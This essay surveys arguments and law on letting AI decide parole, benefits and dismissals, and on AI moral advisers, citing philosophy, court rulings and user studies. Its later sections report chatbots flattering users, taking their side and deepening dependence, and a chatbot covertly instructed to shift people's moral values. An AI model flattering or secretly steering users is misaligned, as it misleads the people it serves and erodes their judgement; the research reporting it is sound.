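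*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), by the philosopher James Moor, argues that evidence should usually settle whether a computer makes a decision. If a computer chooses antibiotics better than doctors do, refusing on principle to use it harms patients. Moor's one exception is that people should keep the choice of their basic goals and values, since the point of using computers is to serve them. A program that tells a parole board only to refuse release has both estimated how likely the prisoner is to reoffend and decided how much risk justifies another year in prison. On this view, the board could let a computer make the estimate but should decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

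In *Computers in Control* (1999), Arthur Kuflik asked when handing authority to a computer is rational and when it is an abdication. He argued that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether it comes from a person or a computer, but must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority. These checks protect the public better than they protect any one person. A parole board that audits its software every December hasn't abdicated, but the audit does little for a prisoner whom the software wrongly refused parole in March.

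Kuflik also thought it can matter who does something, however well a computer would do it. His example was choosing a present for a friend. A computer might pick a scarf she loves, but she would have liked her friend to think about her. Similarly, a defendant may want the person with power over him to have thought about him, even though he doesn't want affection from a judge.

### Bearing the weight

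The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the fullest recent defence of that wish. She thinks some decisions by AI would wrong people even if the system were accurate and unbiased and every expert agreed with it. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone is owed recognition respect, which is the respect due to a person simply for being one, whatever they have done.
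2. When a decision could change someone's life, that respect requires a moral agent to take responsibility for it, aware of what it means for this particular person.
3. AI systems can't do this, because they have no self-awareness or emotions and don't share human vulnerability to things like illness and loss.
4. So leaving such decisions to AI denies people respect, even when the decisions are right.

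The second step requires what she calls "bearing the moral weight". This matters most where someone's role already comes with duties, such as a doctor's to her patients or a judge's to the defendants in his court. Susienka treats driverless cars as a separate matter, which seems right, because a pedestrian wants the car to stop and has no relationship with its driver that a machine could damage.

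She also thinks judges lose something by delegating. A judge who has to sentence the man in front of her keeps having to ask whether the law is just. American juries sometimes acquit people who plainly broke a law because the jurors think the law is wrong, and software that applied the law exactly would never do that.

The second step is the most questionable. A judge could read a program's recommendation, think it through, agree with it, and explain the sentence to the defendant herself. She would then seem to bear responsibility for the sentence, even though the program reached the answer first. So the argument supports requiring a person to take real responsibility for the decision, but not requiring her to work it out unaided. Susienka doubts that this would happen in practice, because people under pressure tend to go along with the machine.

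Nevada's plans for unemployment benefits suggest that claimants have reason to worry. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes an AI tool that reads the transcript and evidence from a hearing and recommends a ruling. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. If she doesn't, she revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't take much responsibility for a decision about someone's income in five minutes, and she has a reason to agree with the tool if she knows that only disagreement leads to an investigation.

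### Verdicts and predictions

Scott Robbins draws the line by what the machine produces. In *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025) he argues that machines shouldn't issue evaluations. "This applicant missed four payments" is a description that anyone can check, while "this applicant is untrustworthy" is an evaluation. He gives four reasons for keeping evaluations away from machines:

- Nobody can measure how often the machine gets them right.
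- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires.
- A machine that evaluates could change people's values, which it shouldn't be in a position to do.
- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI can't supply.

The point about measurement is the most useful here, because we can't compare human and machine error rates without an agreed fact about who deserves parole.

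Institutions can ask for a prediction instead, such as a 20% chance of reoffending, and check it against how many similar prisoners reoffended. But, as in Moor's parole example, someone still has to decide whether 20% is too high a risk for parole. Even if the software applies the cut-off automatically, somebody chose it, and a prisoner can fairly ask who chose it and why.

The point about reasons looks weaker than it used to. Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any decision, and though it may not describe how the model arrived at its output, people's justifications have the same problem. Cox (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that human judges don't provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so the demand doesn't count in favour of human judges. Cox adds that uncertainty about values also undermines the claim that machines decide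 better.

Some choices have no right answer, as with the car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, borrows a test for such cases from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In the example, someone is torn between a career in music and one in accounting, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. So neither option is better, but they aren't equal either, and the person has to commit herself to one kind of life.

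Public bodies also face such choices. Kozlovski mentions scarce medical resources, which could go to the patients who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. A patient who loses out under whichever policy the hospital chooses can't show that the hospital was wrong, but she can expect the people who run it to defend their choice to her. They can't do that if they only adopted whatever the software was already doing.

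### Knowing better and being in charge

Even where there is a right answer, knowing it doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. A dietitian may know better than her neighbours what they should eat, but she has no right to control their diet. The political philosopher David Estlund made this point about government by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He thinks political power has to be justifiable in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are.

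John Danaher applied the argument to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). If officials rely on algorithms to make decisions that the public can't follow or take part in, citizens are in much the same position as people ruled by experts they can't question. He wasn't hopeful about the remedies, because rejecting the algorithms means giving up better decisions, and human review and greater transparency may stop working as the systems become more complex.

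This is a good answer to a company that claims its product should decide parole because it predicts best, but a weaker one once a legislature has authorised the product. A parole board has its power because the law gave it the job, not because it knows more than everyone else, and the law could give part of that job to software. The software's decisions would still be hard to follow, and a prisoner who can't find out what counted against him can't tell whether the software kept to what the legislature authorised.

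### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Many people conclude that anyone facing a serious decision should have a right to have a human make it. The law professor Aziz Huq disagrees. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concentrates on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have good records on, such as welfare and bail. (Susienka cites him as a supporter of the right, but his article argues against it.)

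He begins with a case that seems to favour the right. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance, and an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq then considers the possible justifications in turn. He rejects accuracy because machines usually make fewer errors than people on tasks both can perform, as the New York bail study suggests. He also rejects the right to be given reasons, since governments often act without giving any, as when courts turn down appeals without explanation. People also build reasons into a program when they choose its aims and data.

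A machine may even be better for a person's dignity. A benefit claimant who goes before an official has to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who may be in a hurry or dislike her, and she might prefer to fill in a form. Huq suspects that the wish for a human to decide is partly habit and that the next generation may not share it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, also suggests that people may come to demand decisions by AI.

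Susienka objects that statistics describe groups, while each person deserves a judgement about her own case. Huq accepts a narrow version of this. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, and a friend who is looking at it both believe the screen is blue now. Both have good grounds, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. For the same reason, it would be wrong to convict a party guest of theft because nine in ten of the guests stole something, since the evidence against him would be the same if he were innocent. But bail and parole decisions are largely predictions, and Huq sees no general objection to using statistics for those.

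Taylor's own complaint was that she could have corrected the mistake if someone had listened. Huq replies that human review tends to add errors. One study found that probation officers' overrides made a risk tool's predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences roughly doubled by one estimate, and being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a sentence. If people can appeal to a human, undeserving applicants will appeal too, and Huq expects that wealth and education will often determine who appeals. He would rather fix the system for everyone through a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

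The evidence on overrides doesn't fit Taylor's case well, because probation officers and judges were using discretion to depart from a formula, whereas the official who helped Taylor was checking whether the information about her was true. People are much better at that, and it is harder for someone like Elizabeth Taylor to exploit. Huq would say the agency should clean up its data, and it should, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge such decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system, and her case is a good argument for having both.

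Huq would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks include many of the questions that come up at trials, and out of cases where nobody has a good measure of what matters, such as how much a teacher contributes. He is not convinced that a state earns its citizens' allegiance partly by letting them take part in decisions about them, though he admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to that claim.

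His argument does show that the comparison has to be with real judges. A judge who rules against a man because of his accent, or because it is late on a Friday, hasn't recognised him as an equal either. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against concluding that machines should take over because people decide badly, since decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. This is fair, but it doesn't help a defendant whose judge ignores those considerations. Susienka concedes that someone with good reason to expect bias might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't necessarily deny him one.

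### Ten thousand benefit claims

Suppose an office decides 10,000 unemployment claims a year (the numbers here are invented). Its referees hear each claimant and wrongly refuse 600 people who qualify. A machine that reads only the application form would wrongly refuse 300, and it would pay the same number of people who don't qualify as the referees do. But claimants couldn't reason with the machine as they can with a referee.

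The 300 include people who weren't among the original 600. Suppose the referees and the machine would both wrongly refuse the same 200 people. The machine then pays 400 people whom the referees would have refused, but wrongly refuses 100 whom they would have paid. One of the 100 is a woman who left her job because her violent former husband had started waiting outside the building. She ticked the form's box for "left voluntarily", and a referee would have asked her why she left.

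Anyone who wants to keep the referees has to accept 300 more wrongful refusals a year. Some of the people wrongly refused will fall behind on their rent so that everyone can have a hearing, and a hearing with a bored referee may not be worth much to them. The machine's lack of compassion is not a sufficient objection, because compassion for the 400 is a reason to use it.

Anyone who prefers the machine has to accept that the woman still has a complaint, even though 400 other people are better off. She had a decisive reason, and the office set up the process so that nobody would hear it. Telling her about the benefit to others explains the policy but doesn't give her what the law entitles her to. If Susienka is right, even some people whom the machine correctly refused have lost something, though it is hard to weigh that loss against unpaid rent.

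Most of the disagreement goes away if the machine decides first and a referee hears anyone who contests a refusal. Suppose 150 of the 300 people it wrongly refused appeal, along with 350 whom it rightly refused, and the referee decides 80% of the cases in each group correctly. She grants benefits to 120 people who qualify and 70 who don't. Wrongful refusals fall from 300 to 180, and total errors fall by 50. At three hours each, the hearings take 1,500 hours, compared with 30,000 for hearing all 10,000 claims.

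Huq's worry about undeserving appeals would come true if more than 600 rightly refused people appealed, instead of 350, because the referee would then make more mistakes than she corrected. At her level of accuracy, appeals reduce total errors as long as more than one in five has merit. Even below that they could be worth having, because refusing someone who can't pay her rent is usually worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify.

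The other 150 people the machine wrongly refused never appeal, perhaps because they assume the computer must be right. The office could help by telling each person in plain language which facts led to the refusal, and by checking a random sample of refusals itself.

### What the law provides

European law has included something like a right to a human decision since France passed a data-protection law in 1978, but Huq finds that the early versions had little practical effect. The current version, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, has been in force since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if other law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the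 contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22. According to official guidance, the article doesn't apply if a person meaningfully reviews the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review.

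In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. Had the court agreed, the lender could have said that a person had decided and SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, leaving her without protection from either. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

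Governments have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This proposal was separate from the AI Act changes that took effect in July 2026. Britain had already loosened its own version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant decisions to be fully automated as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. This resembles the arrangement in the benefits example, and whether it works depends on how easy it is to appeal.

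In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that Article 22 has secured neither accurate decisions nor dignity. He would involve people before, after and above the automated process, instead of relying on a human inside it.

American law has no general equivalent. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, but barred them from making it the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

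California has gone further for employees. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based only on an automated system. He had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law applies from 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result, using either the information behind it or other material such as personnel records and witness interviews. If that person can't, the employer may not use the result. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on software and whom to contact, and must describe the data about them on request.

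Because the reviewer's job is to block dismissals that the evidence doesn't support, her mistakes are less worrying than those of an official who can override a machine in either direction. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports an employee for chronic absence when his file shows that he is on protected leave. A reviewer who opens the file will catch that. She may miss a mistake that only the worker could explain, such as a report that he left early without permission when his supervisor had given it verbally. The worker receives the notice with the decision, so unless the employer chooses to interview him first, he can explain only after he has lost his job.

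## Can technology improve human judgement without replacing it?

A reviewer who checks a machine's decision about a worker is only useful if she judges well. Technology could help her judge better while still leaving the decision to her. For example, it could bring up the worker's leave records, remind her to look for evidence in his favour, or prompt her to explain why she believes the software.

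Help of this kind comes in about five forms, and each of them can bypass a person's reasoning instead of supporting it:

| Kind of help | What she still does | How it can bypass her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplying facts** | Decides what they mean and what to do | Someone else picks the facts she sees |
| **Correcting a bias** | Judges the case again | It may "correct" a judgement that wasn't a mistake |
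| **Changing the default** | Objects, if she notices | It works through inertia |
| **Advising** | Accepts or rejects the advice | She can accept it without understanding it |
| **Questioning** | Finds the answer and the reasons | Leading questions can steer her |

### Facts, biases and defaults

Supplying facts is the least controversial kind of help. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin end up. An app that told her would help her do what she already wanted. Helping this way gets harder when there are too many facts for anyone to read. An app that sorts care homes by price will lead people to different homes than one that sorts them by staff turnover, even if every entry in both lists is true.

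Some of the best evidence that technology can improve judgement comes from training against known biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game that detected common mistakes in their thinking, such as looking only for evidence that supports a hunch, and let them practise avoiding these mistakes. Their bias scores fell by about a third straight away and were still down by about a quarter at least two months later, when they no longer had the game to help them, so they had learned from the training.

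People who do better on a test of bias might not make better decisions at work. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge looked into this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019) by giving graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without telling them it was connected to the debiasing training. Students who had already been trained were clearly less likely to choose the worse option that the case made tempting.

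Moral judgements may need similar correction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose using AI to counter ignorance, confusion and bias, and use kidney transplant allocation as their test case. For example, a hospital could ask its staff which facts about patients should count, then have software point out when their choices seem to depend on something else, such as a patient's accent. The staff would then have to decide whether they had made a mistake or had left a relevant fact off their list.

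A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes nudges that make people think from nudges that work because people don't think. A waiting period before a large purchase gives the buyer time to reason, whereas a default takes effect when people do nothing.

Defaults can greatly change what people choose. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, and when they had to choose without any default, 79% chose to donate. The opt-out default was a good one because it came close to what people chose when they had to think about it, though it didn't improve anyone's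 judgement.

Most nudges have much smaller effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), found that nudges reported in academic journals raised the behaviour they were meant to encourage by 8.7 percentage points on average. In trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points. Journals' preference for publishing successes seems to explain much of the gap.

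Lara worries more about nudges by software that learns from each user's past behaviour and keeps rearranging that user's options accordingly. Anyone can read an organ-donation form and complain about it, but if an app shows every user a different screen and changes it daily, there may be no common version for people to read and complain about.

### Two advisers and one father

An artificial moral adviser is software meant to help people make better moral decisions. Designs differ mainly in whether the adviser gives answers or asks questions.

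Giubilini and Savulescu base their adviser on the "ideal observer" of the American philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth thought that calling an act right means roughly that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly at once, has no personal stake or passing emotions, and is always consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu keep most of this but let each user supply the principles. The adviser then tells her what she ought to do *if* those are her principles.

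Suppose Helen's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen three times this year. He wants to stay in his house, and she has to decide whether to press him to move into a care home. One simple way to build the adviser would be to have her say how much each consideration matters, and then score the options out of ten (all the numbers are invented):

| | His wishes (50%) | His safety (30%) | Strain on the family (20%) | Total |
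|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home, with two carer visits a day** | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| **Care home** | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |

The adviser would tell Helen to keep her father at home and arrange the visits, and list the care home as second best. It could also find out which agencies have carers free and what they charge. In a few seconds she would have an answer that might have taken her weeks.

The answer depends heavily on the weights. If Helen moves weight from his wishes to his safety, the care home scores higher once his wishes count for less than about 31%. She may not know whether they should count for 50% or 30%, because nobody has asked her to put a number on it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the adviser could instead ask her about a range of situations and work out her principles from her answers.

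Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, would have the software ask Helen what she thinks she should do, and then examine her answer. Suppose she says that her father has to move because it isn't safe at home. The assistant might ask what she means by "safe", and whether she knows how often people fall in care homes. In Britain, care home residents fall about three times as often as older people living at home, though this is partly because residents are frailer.

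It could remind her that last year she defended his right to keep driving because it was his life, and ask what has changed. It might describe how a utilitarian and a Kantian would see the case. Lara and Deckers would also let it monitor her for things that impair judgement, so it might point out that she has slept only four hours and could decide tomorrow. It would help her carry out her decision but would never tell her what to decide.

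Lara and Deckers make two objections to a software adviser that gives answers. The user doesn't have to understand how her principles led to the recommendation, so if the software stopped working she might decide no better than before. She also has little reason to question those principles, especially if she thinks the software is reliable. Giubilini and Savulescu reply to the second objection that surprising advice will make people reconsider. A strict utilitarian whose adviser keeps telling her to give away half her income may decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all.

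That will sometimes happen, but only when the advice is surprising enough to bother her. If it is wrong in a way she finds comfortable, she will probably take it.

The Socratic design has the opposite problem. If the hospital wants to discharge Helen's father on Friday, she may not have time for a searching conversation about the meaning of "safe". Lara admits that some users will find the questions unpleasant and that the assistant will suit people who already want to examine their lives. People who most need to question their views may be the least likely to use it.

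Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels, in *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), think a single Socratic AI isn't enough. They propose several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition and with its own point of view. A Confucian one might talk to Helen about what children owe their parents, while a Stoic one might ask which of her worries she can do anything about. She would hear reasons that a neutral questioner might never raise. She could also go from one AI to another until one agreed with her, as people do with their friends. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser made of several language models, so designs with more than one voice are no longer only proposals.

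### Following moral advice without understanding it

Suppose Helen keeps her father at home because the adviser recommended it, without understanding why that is right. Her father may be just as well off as if she had understood, but several philosophers think her decision still lacks something.

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish "authority machines", which tell people what is right, from "inspiration machines", which get people to see it. Similarly, a friend can tell you that it is raining, or point at the window so that you look for yourself. Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to be inspiration machines, and think Lara and Deckers's design comes closest.

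There are several arguments against moral deference, or believing that something is right because somebody else says so. Alison Hills argues that understanding why an act is right helps with new cases in a way that just knowing it is right doesn't. If Helen understands that her father minds losing his garden more than he fears another fall, she can work out what to do when he starts leaving the gas on. If she only knows that the adviser said he should stay at home, she will have to ask it again.

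Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to each other to use their own moral judgement, because a community finds and corrects its moral mistakes together, and someone who always defers leaves that work to everybody else. Roger Crisp and Robert Howell argue from virtue. In their view, a good person acts well because she sees what matters, and she gets better at seeing it through practice, which she doesn't get by deferring.

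These are good reasons for an adviser to explain itself, but they don't show that Helen should ignore advice whose reasoning she can't follow. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, so almost by definition, obeying a machine can't morally enhance anyone. They accept that people who obey it may still do the right thing. Helen's father has to live with the result, and he might reasonably care more about that than about her moral growth.

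Deference can even be the more conscientious choice. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) defends deference partly on the grounds that people sometimes have good reason to distrust their own judgement. Suppose Helen's brother knows that paying for carers will use up his inheritance. If he asks a sensible friend what would be right and does what she says, he seems to be acting well, because he has noticed that he isn't impartial.

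His friend has earned that trust over many years, and he can remember when she was right. It is hard to see how software could build a similar record. A car company can count crashes, but people would have to agree on the answers to moral questions before they could count how often a moral adviser was right.

An inspiration machine avoids some of this difficulty, because it can be useful without being reliable. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke prompts her to check, and she finds a mistake. In the same way, a chatbot could ask Helen something that made her think, even if it had no moral knowledge. But a question such as "are you sure you want to put him in a home?" is hardly neutral. The chatbot would also have to seem worth listening to without seeming like an authority, which is difficult.

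### Whose values does the adviser have?

Even an adviser that works from the user's principles needs some limits. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts install "moral filters" to stop it from ever recommending, for example, killing or stealing. They admit that either is occasionally right, but think such cases are rare enough for people to handle without the adviser.

The panel's choices matter more as the filters become more detailed. Hardly anyone would object to a filter against advising murder, but a filter against advising a woman to have an abortion, or against advising her not to, would let a few people settle a question that divides citizens. Giubilini and Savulescu would also allow different versions for different outlooks, so a Catholic could use an adviser designed by Catholic experts. This respects the user's outlook but gives those experts a good deal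 of power over what Catholics do.

Lara wants the Socratic assistant to be neutral about values. It would insist only on clear concepts, correct facts, sound logic and an understanding of how other people see the matter. These requirements are much easier to agree on than a moral theory, but they aren't completely neutral. If a user's judgements rest on conflicting principles, Lara and Deckers would have the assistant press the user to find a further principle that reconciles them. Helen might think that she owes her father loyalty and her children time, and that no single principle ranks the two. Many philosophers would agree with her, but the assistant would treat their view as a mistake.

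Fixing values in software could also stop people from improving them. Lara and Deckers point out that in the nineteenth century many people held views about slavery and women that are now plainly unacceptable. A machine that had made everyone's moral decisions based on those views might have preserved them. They use this argument against machines that people obey, but it also applies, more weakly, to an adviser that millions of people consult.

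Another objection is that good advice also helps people act on bad principles. Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that their adviser would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint, which is why they want filters. But filters against killing or stealing would miss a great deal of wrongdoing that is legal. Suppose Helen's brother believes that looking after parents is women's work. An adviser that accepted this could draw up a well-organised rota that gave Helen every shift.

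A Socratic assistant would at least ask him why. He might find that he had no reason, or that he had rejected the same argument when his boss made it. But he might have a consistent, well-informed view that sisters should do the caring, and then the assistant would have nothing left to object to. Checking for consistency exposes hypocrisy much more easily than it exposes bad values that someone sincerely holds.

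Current AI systems may also be too inconsistent to act as moral advisers. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is supposed to give the same advice whenever it has the same principles and facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models and found that small changes of wording had little effect on their verdicts. Telling the story from a different person's point of view had a large effect, and changing how the question was set up had the largest. If Helen and her brother each described the same quarrel to the same chatbot, each might get a verdict in their own favour.

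### Would a human teacher do better?

Lara prefers a carefully designed machine to a good teacher, though both can ask awkward questions. The machine can search more information, is available at any hour, and has no feelings to get in the way. In 2021 he thought its main weakness was slow, clumsy conversation, which is no longer much of a problem.

His claim about neutrality has held up less well. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot endorsed what the person was doing 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Neither openly challenged people more than a few percent of the time.

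The human advisers were strangers recruited online, and a trained teacher would presumably challenge people more. A chatbot instructed to act like Socrates might too. Lara advises designers not to give an assistant a human appearance or make it mirror the user's emotions, because people may become attached to it and stop thinking critically. Companies that sell chatbots often have the opposite incentive, since people come back to products they like.

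Flattery can do harm even in one conversation. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), had people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Those whose chatbot took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted it more. Users' ratings are therefore a poor way to judge a moral adviser.

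### Did judgement improve, or only change?

An adviser can change someone's mind without improving her judgement. To show improvement, researchers need a correct answer to compare with hers, or evidence that she reasons better afterwards without help. If an adviser can push people equally well towards either answer, its success in persuading them isn't evidence of which answer is better.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed how easily moral judgements can change. They asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for this and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers before asking them about a similar dilemma, such as whether to push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram.

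People tended to agree with whichever answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. In the bridge case, the advice changed which side had a majority. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That model is long out of date, but a more consistent adviser could be just as persuasive, and all its users' judgements would then shift in the same direction.

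*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar result from conversations. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds and four with one that wasn't. The persuasive chatbot moved their ratings by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, towards strictness or leniency as the researchers chose, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. The other chatbot didn't change their ratings. The participants liked both equally and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. The study was small, so the true effects may well be smaller. But since people moved in both directions, the conversations can't all have improved their judgement.

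Factual beliefs are easier to assess. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. The conversations had little effect on belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggests that people were responding to the evidence rather than becoming more sceptical of everything.

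People's beliefs became more accurate in that study, but only because the model told the truth. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Someone who changes her mind after hearing twenty true claims has reasoned well, but she would have reasoned in much the same way from false ones and ended up worse informed.

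Forecasts also have correct answers, eventually. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people questions about future events and let them consult a language model. Those with a strong model were 24 to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no forecasts. It is less clear that the strong model improved people's judgement as well as their forecasts, because they may only have copied its numbers, and nobody tested them without it.

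The most encouraging evidence for questioning comes from a modest experiment in 2023. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people whether the reasons given for various claims really supported them. Some had an AI system that told them whether the reasoning was sound and why, while others had one that turned the same explanation into a question. People who got questions spotted bad reasoning more accurately than those who got explanations or no help. This supports Lara and Deckers's basic idea, although the questions were about logic, and people might be less willing to answer equally good questions from a moral assistant.

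Larger trials of everyday advice have been disappointing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships said later that they had followed its advice. After two or three weeks, they were no better off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies.

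In the donation study, the 423 people who decided how to split the prize gave away £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. Those differences could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues can't rule out that the chatbot made people give a little less, since the figures are compatible with anything from about £10 less than with no advice to £1 more. People seem to have admired the chatbot's advice without acting on it, since they rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

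When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised people and named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the person it was talking to. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted roughly this from an adviser that works with the user's own values, but it also means that a person hoping for an independent opinion may get her own opinion back.

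### Predicting what someone would choose

An adviser that knows a person well enough could predict her decision without talking to her. This is most tempting in medicine, when a patient is unconscious and doctors have to ask relatives what she would have wanted. Relatives get it wrong about a third of the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a computer could predict a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model could also learn from the patient's own emails, medical records and earlier choices. This would partly answer the objection that using statistics means treating the patient as one of a crowd.

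Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built a simple version using GPT-4o and tried it with 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over. The participants told the software what mattered to them, such as staying independent or avoiding pain. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided for each whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped. After each decision, they saw what the software would have chosen for them and why, and told it whether they agreed.

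They agreed in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%. But in nine of those cases the software had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and its reasons changed their mind. So it had correctly predicted only 56 choices, or 75%. A rule that ignored the person, and chose resuscitation in the first two scenarios and none in the other three, would have matched 53 of the 75, counting from the study's results. That rule was chosen with the results already known, and 15 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the software's predictions seem to have depended mostly on the scenario, with little adjustment for the person.

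The nine changes of mind may have happened because the software reminded people of something they cared about and had overlooked, in which case it helped them think. Or people may have gone along with a persuasive paragraph it wrote about a frightening subject they hadn't thought through. Sim and colleagues noticed that the influence ran in both directions, but their study can't show which explanation is right. Asking the same people again a month later, without showing them the software's reasons, would help answer that.

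A patient who can still communicate can read a prediction of what he would want, disagree with it, and perhaps understand himself a little better. Once he can't communicate, the prediction becomes a decision made for him unless someone is free to reject it. Some of Sim and colleagues' participants imagined using software to defend their wishes against quarrelling relatives, while others wanted a human to approve whatever it predicted.

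The prediction about Helen's father might be useful evidence alongside what she remembers of him. Either could be wrong, since she can't bear to let him go and the software may be drawing on a remark that he hated hospitals, which he made after a bad dinner in one. While he is well, he can discuss the prediction with her, correct it, and say whether the doctors should rely on her or the software if the two differ.

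## Does relying on machines weaken human judgement?

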